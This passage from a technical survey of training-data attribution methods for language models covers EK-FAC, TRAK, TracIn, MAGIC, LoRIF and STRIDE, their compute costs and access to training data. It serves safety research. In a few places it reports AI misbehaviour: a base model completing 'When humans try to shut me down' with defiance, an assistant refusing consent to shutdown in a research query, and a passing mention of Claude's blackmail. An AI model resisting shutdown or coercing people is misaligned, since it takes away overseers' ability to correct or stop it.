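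The researcher expresses the query gradient in terms of the EK-FAC directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus the damping term λ, and converts the result back. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of its average curvature. If λ were much larger than all the curvatures, every component would be divided by about the same number, and the score would become a dot product of two gradients.

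Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain dot product on small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than the dot product. For the language model, the researchers could only approximate the response, which they did by running many optimization steps.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison on a language model small enough for a more careful iterative solver to compute the reference scores. The rank correlation with those scores was 0.61 for EK-FAC, 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for the dot product. Leaving out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, lowered EK-FAC's correlation to 0.52. Grosse and colleagues left these layers out of all their language-model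 calculations, so they may have missed influence that passes through attention. Both comparisons measure how well EK-FAC solves the influence formula, not whether the formula predicts the effect of retraining.

### Keyword filtering and query batching

EK-FAC does nothing about the cost of training gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

The simpler way is to compute gradients only for training sequences that are likely to be influential. One group ranked sequences with a version of BM25, a standard keyword search score that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, then calculated influence for the top 10,000. Bao and colleagues instead filtered by meaning, using a separate model that gives texts with similar meanings similar numerical representations.

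Either filter can exclude the most influential training data. If a model learned to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" from dialogues about forged checks and stolen passwords, a keyword search would keep texts about houses and explosions and exclude most of those dialogues. When a similarity search chose the candidates, a list of influential examples that all resemble the query is therefore weak evidence of copying. Grosse and colleagues also warn that the filter may be the reason two queries produce different lists.

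Query batching avoids this bias. A training example's gradient does not depend on the query, so a researcher can compute it once, take its dot product with many stored query vectors and discard it. Storing the query vectors takes a lot of memory, because each one contains a number for every weight under study. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of the query vector into a matrix of rank 32, which changed the scores very little. In the example layer, this replaces 4 million numbers with 160,000. They could then hold hundreds of queries in memory and scan millions of unfiltered sequences, though this was still only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

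A query can also combine many outputs, which suits broad behaviors, such as deception, that no single sentence captures. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that supports this. The researcher samples several answers to a prompt, has another model rate how strongly each shows the behavior, and uses the ratings to weight the answers' gradients.

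### Datamodels

A different approach is to learn the effects of training data from many actual retraining runs. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, records the behavior *f* of each, and fits a linear regression that predicts *f* from which examples were in the subset. The result is a datamodel, and the regression weight of each example is its attribution score. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the fitting problem as

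$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(\theta^\star(S_j))\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

$S_j$ is the *j*th subset, and $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which examples it contains. The last term pushes the weights of unimportant examples to zero.

A datamodel estimates an example's average effect across random subsets of a chosen size, which can differ from its effect in the full dataset. Suppose the model that fits the mean is trained on every possible pair of the earlier data points 1, 2, 3 and 10. The datamodel's weights are then 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5, and adding the two weights for any pair predicts its mean exactly. Adding all four weights predicts 8 for the full dataset, but its mean is 4.

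Datamodels don't use gradients or assume that training converged. They assume that the effects of individual training examples add up, so they miss cases in which two examples matter only together. They can also require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models, which rules them out for large language models.

Park and colleagues use the same kind of experiment to evaluate other attribution methods. They train models on random subsets of the data, add up a method's scores for the examples in each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score, and it equals 1 when the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order. It measures how well a method predicts the effects of large random changes to the data, but someone tracing a refusal may care about the effect of removing one small,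 carefully chosen group.

### Random projection

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, aims to predict the results of the same retraining experiments using only a handful of trained models. It first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. Each training example then becomes a data point whose features are the entries of its gradient, and training the network becomes logistic regression on those features. Statisticians already have a good formula for how deleting one point changes a logistic regression.

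A gradient with a billion entries is too long to use directly, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to reduce it to a few thousand numbers. This projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), and the regression depends only on those dot products. With 4,000 numbers per example, the curvature matrix is 4,000 by 4,000, regardless of the model's size. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets very small scores to zero.

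The counterfactual is what the linear version of the model would have learned without the example. This version holds the gradient features fixed, so it leaves out any change during training in how the network represents its inputs.

TRAK's accuracy has varied widely between tests. Park and colleagues found that it predicted retraining about as well as datamodels on image classifiers and a small language model, with less than a hundredth of the training. In the comparison by Bao and colleagues, TRAK's rank correlation was 0.01, the lowest of any method. But they compared each method with the influence score in a single model, while TRAK averages over several models trained on different data, so the low correlation does not show that TRAK would fail to predict retraining.

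LoGra compresses each layer's gradient separately. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that projects a layer's inputs to 16 numbers and its output gradients to 16, so each weight matrix contributes 16 × 16 = 256 numbers. For the example layer, the two projections need 80,000 random numbers, while projecting the whole gradient directly to 256 numbers would need about a billion. LoGra then applies the damped influence formula to the compressed gradients, so it estimates the same local change to the finished model as EK-FAC does, except for the information lost in the projection.

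TrackStar uses the same kind of projection and curvature correction, then scales every gradient to length 1. This stops examples with unusually large gradients from appearing near the top for every query. The scaling also discards information about how strongly each example affects the parameters, so TrackStar scores are better for ranking examples than for predicting how much a behavior would change.

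All these methods can miss an influential passage because of how they calculate a document's gradient. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a token, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. For a token with probability 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the log-odds gradient. A phrase the model has learned thoroughly, such as a stock refusal, therefore contributes almost nothing, and averaging over a long document dilutes it further.

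Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. They switched to log-odds gradients for the training documents and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Attribution methods then recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents.

Switching to log-odds gradients makes influence scores harder to interpret, because the model was trained on the usual loss, under which a well-learned token has little effect on the weights by the end of training. But the same token may have had a large effect earlier, when the model gave it a low probability. A retraining test supports the switch. On an existing benchmark of real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the usual method and by 40% with log-odds gradients.

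### Following the path of training

Methods that look only at the finished model cannot see when an example did its work. TracIn, introduced by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, goes back through training and asks how much the loss on the query fell each time the model trained on a given example. If training uses one example at a time, with learning rate $\eta_t$ at step *t*, the score is approximately

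$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)^\top\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $z_q$ is the query. The sum covers the steps that used *z*. There is no curvature matrix, and the dot product is positive when a step that improves the fit to *z* also improves the fit to the query. In practice, researchers do not save the parameters at every step, so they add up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint matters too. In a digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because gradients are tiny by the end.

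*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time. Strictly speaking, then, it does not estimate what would happen with different data. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as giving credit for actual work done during training.

Suppose a model trains on two identical refusals in a row, and the loss on a test refusal falls from 3 to 1.5 and then to 1. TracIn credits the first with 1.5 and the second with 0.5, which accounts for the whole improvement. Deleting either one would leave a final loss of 1.5, so each has a leave-one-out effect of only 0.5. Garima and colleagues consider TracIn better here because it does not overlook duplicated data. This is a fair point if the goal is to find what taught the model to refuse, but TracIn gives the wrong answer about whether the refusal would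 survive without an example.

What TracIn leaves out is the effect of one update on all the later ones. Unrolled differentiation includes it. For the same simple kind of training, the estimated effect of skipping *z* at step *t*\* in a run of *T* steps is

$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T) \approx \eta_{t^*}\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\, \nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$$

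$H_t$ is the curvature on the data used at step *t*. Each factor in the product determines how much of the change is left after one more step. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, every later step removes a tenth of what is left, and about 12% of the change remains after 20 steps. In a direction with zero curvature, all of it remains.

SOURCE makes this affordable by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. In the simplified version that Yu and colleagues use, the pull of an example in a direction with curvature μ gets multiplied by

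$$F(\mu) = \frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^{K}}{\mu}$$

where *K* is the number of steps in the segment. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, *F* is about 1 when the curvature is 1, the same as in the influence function, which divides by the curvature. When the curvature is 0.0001, the undamped influence function multiplies by 10,000, but *F* is only about 10. TracIn would use 10 in both directions. SOURCE thus behaves like an influence function where training had time to settle and like TracIn where it did not. It ignores changes within a segment, and the version used by Yu and colleagues also ignores the effect of one segment on the next.

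MAGIC records the information needed to replay training, then differentiates the query through every step instead of dividing training into segments. This gives the exact rate at which the final behavior changes with the weight of each example. The rate applies only to that run and its data order. Predicting the effect of removing examples entirely still requires a linear approximation, and for a group of examples, it also requires adding up their separate effects.

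Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model on 400 subsets of the data. The linear datamodeling score was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Most of the error in the last three methods, which use less compute, therefore came from their shortcuts rather than from the straight-line approximation, at least in this model and for random removals. They advise using the method closest to full unrolled differentiation that a project's compute allows.

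MAGIC and SOURCE both need access to the training run. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen released only the final weights, so researchers can use these methods on those models only to study fine-tuning they do themselves.

### Sources of error along the path

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured where methods that follow the path of training make errors. They removed one example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and compared the actual change in loss with the change the method predicted.

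The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most path-based formulas assume plain gradient descent, as in the equations above, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Removing an example therefore also changes later steps through these running averages. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for this in AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for some of their models, all trained with AdamW.

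| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct formula helped in every case, but the correlation for Llama was still only 0.28 at the higher learning rate. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. Larger learning rates make each step less linear, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. Predictions were nearly perfect for examples used just before training ended and much worse for those used early. Rounding errors and other hardware effects were small by comparison.

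This result and MAGIC's score of 0.98 come from different tests, so they may not conflict, even though MAGIC also relies on a straight line. Ranking the effects of single examples at single steps is much harder than ranking large random subsets, where many small errors can cancel out. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and the plain gradient-descent formula they started from also approximates the curvature at each step, which MAGIC does not. Part of the error they attribute to the straight line may therefore come from the curvature approximation.

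The weaker predictions for early examples matter most if those examples taught a model its general rule about harm. Deng and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In small image networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so researchers could at least use it to identify the least reliable scores.

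### From pretraining through fine-tuning

A refusal may depend on both pretraining text and fine-tuning examples. A pretraining document changes the base model, and fine-tuning then starts from that changed model. The influence formula for a single stage of training has no term for how that change affects fine-tuning.

One shortcut is to compute everything in the fine-tuned model, including the gradient of the pretraining document. This is possible when both stages predict tokens. If fine-tuning replaced the output layer, for example to turn the model into a classifier of harmful requests, the shortcut fails because the model can no longer predict the document's next word. Even when the shortcut is possible, it measures how training on the document would change the model now, after fine-tuning may have removed or hidden what the model originally learned from the document.

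Bao and colleagues instead connect the two stages, building on a 2020 method for simpler models. They treat fine-tuning as though it minimized the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how a small change in the pretrained parameters carries over to the fine-tuned ones:

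$$\frac{d\theta^{\text{ft}}}{d\theta^{\text{pt}}} = \alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$$

Combining this with the ordinary influence of a pretraining document *z* on the pretrained parameters gives the multi-stage influence:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

Bao and colleagues leave out the constant α, which does not affect the ranking, and approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC. Fine-tuning leaves the document's effect unchanged in directions where the fine-tuning loss is flat. Where the fine-tuning curvature is nine times α, only a tenth of the effect remains, because the fine-tuning data largely determines the result.

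The penalty is a mathematical convenience that ordinary fine-tuning does not include. To justify it, Bao and colleagues measured how far the weights of two models moved during fine-tuning and found that the distance was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. The weights therefore stayed close to where they began, but the measurement doesn't establish that they moved as the penalty implies. Small changes in weights can also have large effects on behavior, which is why fine-tuning works.

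Multi-stage influence was tested on a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters by searching for the sentences behind its factual answers, such as where a person was born. With light damping, it found the right sentences more often than single-stage influence or BM25 did, though it was far from perfect. With heavier damping, its advantage over single-stage influence mostly disappeared because both methods approximated a dot product of gradients.

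In a case study, a larger model, Dolly, generated the answer that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence said that they were not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the nineteenth century. So an influential document can contradict the answer it helped produce. The article's relevance to the subject is less surprising, because a similarity search had chosen the candidates.

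SOURCE also handles several training stages, by treating pretraining and fine-tuning as successive segments of one run. Bao and colleagues consider it well suited to the task but could not compare the two methods because no implementation of SOURCE was available. The library by Quirke and colleagues now includes one.

Bao and colleagues' derivation of multi-stage influence assumes that fine-tuning used a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption, because a change in pretraining would also change the answers that the model later writes and trains on. The formula omits this effect, which could be large in a model like Olmo 3, whose safety scores rose most during reinforcement learning.

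## What attribution costs at scale

Computing gradients for a whole training set takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to run the text forward through the model and four to carry the gradient back. One pass over a corpus therefore costs roughly as much as training on it:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens of text, about the scale of the smaller Olmo 3 model, one pass takes 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A data-center GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 175,000 hours, or 20 years, and a thousand of them would need about a week.

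Researchers who want to reuse the gradients for later queries must also store them. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers of two bytes each would reduce it about 100,000-fold. The corpus contains 2.9 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens, so even the compressed gradients would fill about 380 terabytes.

Searching post-training data takes far less compute and storage. For 2.2 million examples of 1,024 tokens each, the same model would need about 66 GPU-hours and 290 gigabytes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measured time, about 68 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU, to compute and store gradients for a fine-tuning set of that size using Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model.

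A small team can search a whole fine-tuning set but only part of a pretraining corpus. This limits research on safety behavior, since both refusal and Claude's blackmail seem to come partly from pretraining.

### Compressing stored gradients

LoRIF (Low-Rank Influence Functions) reduces the resources needed to store and search gradients. It starts from LoGra's projected gradients. Suppose LoGra projects a layer's gradient to a 400 by 100 matrix, which has 40,000 entries. LoRIF approximates this matrix as the product of a column of 400 numbers and a row of 100, so it stores only 500 numbers. The approximation is good when the gradients from an example's tokens point in similar directions.

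The curvature matrix for those 40,000 entries would have 1.6 billion entries of its own. LoRIF keeps only the *r* directions in which the training gradients are largest and treats all others as flat. The score of a training example *z* for a query *q* is then

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g_q^\top g_z - \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,(v_i^\top g_q)(v_i^\top g_z)\right]$$

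Here $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the compressed gradients of the loss on the query and the example, $v_i$ is one of the directions kept, $\sigma_i^2$ is the curvature along it, and λ is the damping. The first term is a dot product, and the sum reduces the contribution of highly curved directions.

Keeping one column and one row is a crude approximation. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, it preserved only 31% to 39% of the gradients' squared size. But Li and colleagues found that using the saved space for a larger projection works better than using it to store each gradient more exactly. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2, trained on 233,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. The times are for scoring 487 queries and exclude any preparation.

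| Method | Storage (GiB) | Time | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds | 0.01 |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 575 | 3.5 minutes | 0.06 |
| LoGra | 575 | 3.5 minutes | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, small index | 17 | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, large index | 511 | 4.8 minutes | 0.34 |
| EK-FAC | 2 | 20 hours | 0.39 |

EK-FAC was the most accurate and needed little storage, but it recomputes every training gradient for each new batch of queries.

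For larger models, Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score, a measure of accuracy that takes less compute. They trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. On Olmo 3, a small LoRIF index scored nearly as high as LoGra (0.50% against 0.55%) while using a twentieth of the storage. A larger index reached 0.99% and used less than half of LoGra's storage.

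The largest test of LoRIF used Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Preparing the index took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, and each batch of 1,000 queries then took 4 to 14 minutes. LoGra needed 180 hours of preparation, so LoRIF does not make the gradient pass any faster. At 40 kilobytes per example, as in the small Olmo index, a 6-trillion-token corpus would still need about 116 terabytes of storage and the same 175,000 GPU-hours of computation.

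The index is also valid for only one version of the model, so a researcher comparing the origin of a refusal at two stages of post-training has to run the gradient pass twice.

To reduce computation, Li and colleagues truncated each Apertus example to 512 tokens and each Olmo example to 1,024. This could matter for safety behavior because Olmo's fine-tuning examples contain reasoning before the answer, so truncating a long one may remove the refusal.

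### How fast current software runs

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution library that works with models of up to 110 billion parameters. The library is fast partly because, for each layer, it either multiplies the inputs by the output gradients or keeps the two separate, whichever takes less computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, keeping them separate also takes less space if the sequence is shorter than 800 tokens.

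Using EK-FAC on projected gradients, the library scored 84 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, for a 7-billion-parameter model on four H200 GPUs. The rate fell to 16 per second at 32 billion parameters and 5.6 at 110 billion. At these rates, scoring 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the 110-billion-parameter model would take about eight days. Scoring 6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model would take 155,000 GPU-hours, close to the estimate from the formula. But each timing run covered only 512 sequences, so both totals are long extrapolations.

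Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but not at 110 billion. They trained on 512 short sequences, repeated the training with one sequence removed, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. They did this for 50 sequences. The table gives the rank correlations and the time needed to score 64 queries on a single GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory.

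| Method | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 minutes) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (14 minutes) | 0.28 (7.8 hours) | Out of disk space |
| AdamW formula, on a sample of gradient entries | 0.76 (28 seconds) | 0.64 (1.7 minutes) | 0.63 (2.8 minutes) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 seconds) | 0.43 (7 minutes) | 0.40 (57 minutes) |
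| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 seconds) | 0.33 (5 minutes) | 0.37 (6 minutes) |

MAGIC, the most accurate method on GPT-2 in this table, was also the first to run out of memory. The AdamW formula from Deng and colleagues did best on the larger models and used few computing resources. But the training run had only 16 steps, and the formula's errors build up as a run gets longer, so it may do worse on a real fine-tuning run with thousands of steps.

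Quirke and colleagues measured the largest model that their library, Bergson, could handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. The limit was 72 billion parameters for plain dot products of gradients but only 14 billion for EK-FAC, because of its large curvature matrices. They also timed several methods on a 160-million-parameter model as the training set grew a thousandfold, and timed gradient collection for models of up to 12 billion parameters on 1 to 16 GPUs.

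Influence function computations are easy to divide among GPUs, since separate groups of them can process different parts of the data without communicating. Adding GPUs shortens the running time but does not reduce the total GPU-hours. The test on up to 16 GPUs used 10 million tokens, or 1/600,000 of a 6-trillion-token corpus.

MAGIC also requires extra storage and computation because it must work backward through every training step. Bergson can do this in two ways. For a run of 10,000 steps, the first saves roughly 13 intermediate states of the model at a time but repeats the training computation about 13 times. The second saves roughly 100 states and repeats much less of the computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained in full precision, each state takes up 84 gigabytes for the weights and the optimizer's running averages, so 100 states take up 8.4 terabytes.

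Training only a small adapter (a set of added matrices) and leaving the original weights unchanged greatly reduces the compute needed for attribution. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC this way on a 7-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text, to find the tokens that most improved the model's answers on a biosecurity benchmark. When they retrained without the top 10% of tokens, the loss on the benchmark rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. This is good evidence about what the adapter learned, but not about which pretraining text gave the original model its abilities.

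### Estimating influence from overlapping groups

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid computing a gradient for each example. Their method resembles pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory finds a few infected people by testing overlapping groups. They assign each training example to several random groups and learn a small correction to the model's output for each group *k*:

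$$\tilde o_k(x) = o(x) + B(h(x))\,a_k$$

Here *o*(*x*) is the model's usual scores for the next token, and *h*(*x*) is its internal activations on the input *x*. All the groups share the small network *B*, and each group *k* has its own $a_k$. The correction should improve the model's predictions on the group's text and leave its predictions on other text almost unchanged.

For each query, the researchers apply every correction in turn and record how much it lowers the loss. They put the results in a list *y*. If the effects of training examples add up, then *y* ≈ *Mw*, where *M* records which examples are in which groups and *w* contains the scores they want. There are far more examples than groups, so many different sets of scores would fit. STRIDE chooses one in which nearly all the scores are zero:

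$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y-Mw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Its largest setting had 1,000 groups for 11.4 million examples. In theory, several hundred groups can be enough if only about 50 examples matter.

STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100 GPU to handle 500 queries for a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens. About nine of those hours went into learning the corrections, which later queries can reuse. STRIDE's linear datamodeling score was 0.17, compared with 0.11 for LoGra, which would have taken an estimated 52 hours. A search for texts with similar meanings, which ignores the model, scored 0.13 in about three hours, so STRIDE's lead over it is small.

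There are reasons to doubt the scores that Dagli and colleagues' method gives individual documents. They describe its corrections as imitating retraining, but they learn them without using any retrained models. The learning procedure probably doesn't cover the whole corpus either. Just running the model forward over 18.2 billion tokens would take about 35 hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the procedure took nine. When they trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples, the result barely differed from training on random ones, with differences in log-probability from −0.0025 to +0.0055 and no consistent sign.

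STRIDE also assumes that few training examples matter for each query. It typically gave 50 to 60 examples a nonzero score for each pretraining query. It would return a similarly short list even if a refusal depended on thousands of documents.

In one example, the base model Olmo 2 completed the prompt "When humans try to shut me down, I" with a statement that it would not be silenced or stopped. The training text that STRIDE ranked highest was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. The model may have learned something from this use of "shutdown", or the match may be noise, and only a retraining test could tell which.

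### Sampling, smaller models and cheaper scores

The simplest way to save computation is to search a random sample of the corpus. A 1% sample reduces the gradient pass from 175,000 GPU-hours to 1,750.

How much sampling weakens the evidence depends on the question. If 20,000 documents about defiant AIs contribute to a behavior, a 1% random sample will contain about 200 of them, enough to recognize the theme. But if the behavior comes from 20 near-copies of one dialogue, the chance that the sample contains at least one is only 18%. Failing to find a near-copy in a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned a general rule.

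Researchers can instead use a smaller model to calculate the influence of every document in the corpus. This takes a hundredth of the compute with a 70-million-parameter model as with a 7-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model's scores are useful only if training data affects small and large models in the same way.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets, such as Wikipedia alone or text selected for a particular task. They checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a large one a low loss. The results for models with 57 million and 760 million parameters mostly agreed, although the larger model took 175 times as much computation to train. On some tests the results agreed even though the small model's answers were no better than guesses. For a model with 40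 million parameters, agreement was noticeably weaker on two of the six tests, both of which involve answering factual questions.

These experiments compared whole datasets, but attribution has to rank individual examples, which the team tested directly only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, attribution scores computed from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behavior almost as well as scores computed from the large model itself, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. The small drop is less impressive because even the large model's own scores were weak predictors.

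Khaddaj and colleagues also used attribution scores from small language models to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The benefit began to shrink when the small model was trained with a quarter of the large model's computation. This suggests that attribution in language models may require the small model to be much closer in size to the large one than the other experiments imply.

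None of these tests measured refusal, deception or any other safety behavior. A model with 70 million parameters may be too weak to show such behavior, which would leave nothing to trace. For emergent misalignment, the most influential training examples differed even between models that showed the behavior, so a proxy model's ranking of training examples needs to be checked in the model of interest.

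A third option is to use a score that takes less compute. In the GPT-2 results above, leaving out the curvature reduced the linear datamodeling score from 0.31 to 0.06, and comparing internal representations was almost useless. But when Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, simple keyword search reliably found the documents that stated them, while most gradient methods in their standard form found fewer than 35%. TRAK, one of the better gradient methods, found about 90% when a single document stated each fact and under 10% when 50 did.

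Keyword search had an advantage here because the invented facts contained distinctive names, while a general habit of refusing has no such names to search for. Text search also finds documents whether or not they affected the model. Dagli and colleagues added copies of mathematics test problems to a model's training data and looked for them with a method that compares the texts' learned representations. It found the copies for 90% of the problems the model had memorized and 94% of those it had not. Such a search can show that a benchmark prompt was in the training data, but not that the model's refusal depends on it.

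### The cost of retraining tests

Retraining was feasible in these studies mainly because the models were small. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 500 times to calculate their linear datamodeling scores. To measure the effect of removing single examples, they trained it another 2,550 times on a set of only 1,024 sequences. They did one run with all the data and one for each of 50 deletions, then repeated all 51 runs with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

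Training a 7-billion-parameter model 400 times, each time on a random half of 6 trillion tokens, would take 35 million GPU-hours. The same test on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples would take about 13,000 GPU-hours if each run went through its data once. A more targeted test might compare models fine-tuned on all the examples, on all but the most influential ones, and on all but a random group of the same size. With three seeds each, this would take nine runs and about 600 GPU-hours, which a university laboratory could manage.

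For pretraining data, researchers mostly have to use substitutes for retraining, such as taking one extra training step on an example. On GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that gradient methods with higher linear datamodeling scores also did better on this check, which supports using it to compare methods. It is weaker evidence of where a behavior came from. The extra step shows that an example can strengthen a behavior in the finished model, but the model might have learned it just as well without that example.

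### Access to training data

Calculating a training example's influence requires the example itself, so outside researchers need a model's training data as well as its weights. The largest accuracy tests by Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues therefore used Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose developers publish the weights and the fine-tuning data. Olmo's developers also publish the pretraining data.

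European law requires much less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The summary's stated purpose is to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required form as a common minimum. The Commission says the rules for these models apply from August 2, 2025.

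Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of three ranges on the form. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed and private datasets, pages collected by the company's own crawler, some users' chats, and text written by other AI models, including unreleased ones. The summary mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning but does not give the amount or how much of it concerns safety.

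Anyone can download the 86,000 safety prompts used to fine-tune Olmo 3 and retrain the model without them. A training-data summary like Anthropic's may help a publisher guess whether its articles were included, but it contains no examples that an attribution method could score.

Many developers publish even less. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project, which collects and grades these summaries, has found 80 and lists 46 models without one. It criticizes the existing summaries as hard to find, vague and incomplete.

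Developers of closed models can trace behavior to their own data, but outsiders cannot repeat the work. Most evidence that others can check will therefore come from open models, and anyone applying it to a closed model must assume that the closed model acquired the behavior in a similar way. The agreement that Khaddaj and colleagues found does not justify this assumption, because they compared small and large models trained on the same kinds of data.

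## Surface resemblance and abstract influence in large studies

A training example can resemble a model's output in its words or in its idea. For the request about blowing up a house, a safety notice about balloons shares only words, while a dialogue in which someone declines to help forge a check shares only the idea of not helping with a crime. If texts like the balloon notice had the most influence on the refusal, the model might comply with a reworded request. If texts like the forgery dialogue did, the refusal would be more likely to extend to crimes the training data never mentioned.

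Four large studies are relevant to this difference. Only the oldest examined anything close to safety behavior, an assistant's objection to being shut down. The other three examined facts, mathematics and social reasoning.

### The shutdown query at two sizes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study four Anthropic research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages of pretraining text.

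In the shutdown query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to being shut down. The assistant does not consent, replying that it enjoys living and learning and wants to continue.

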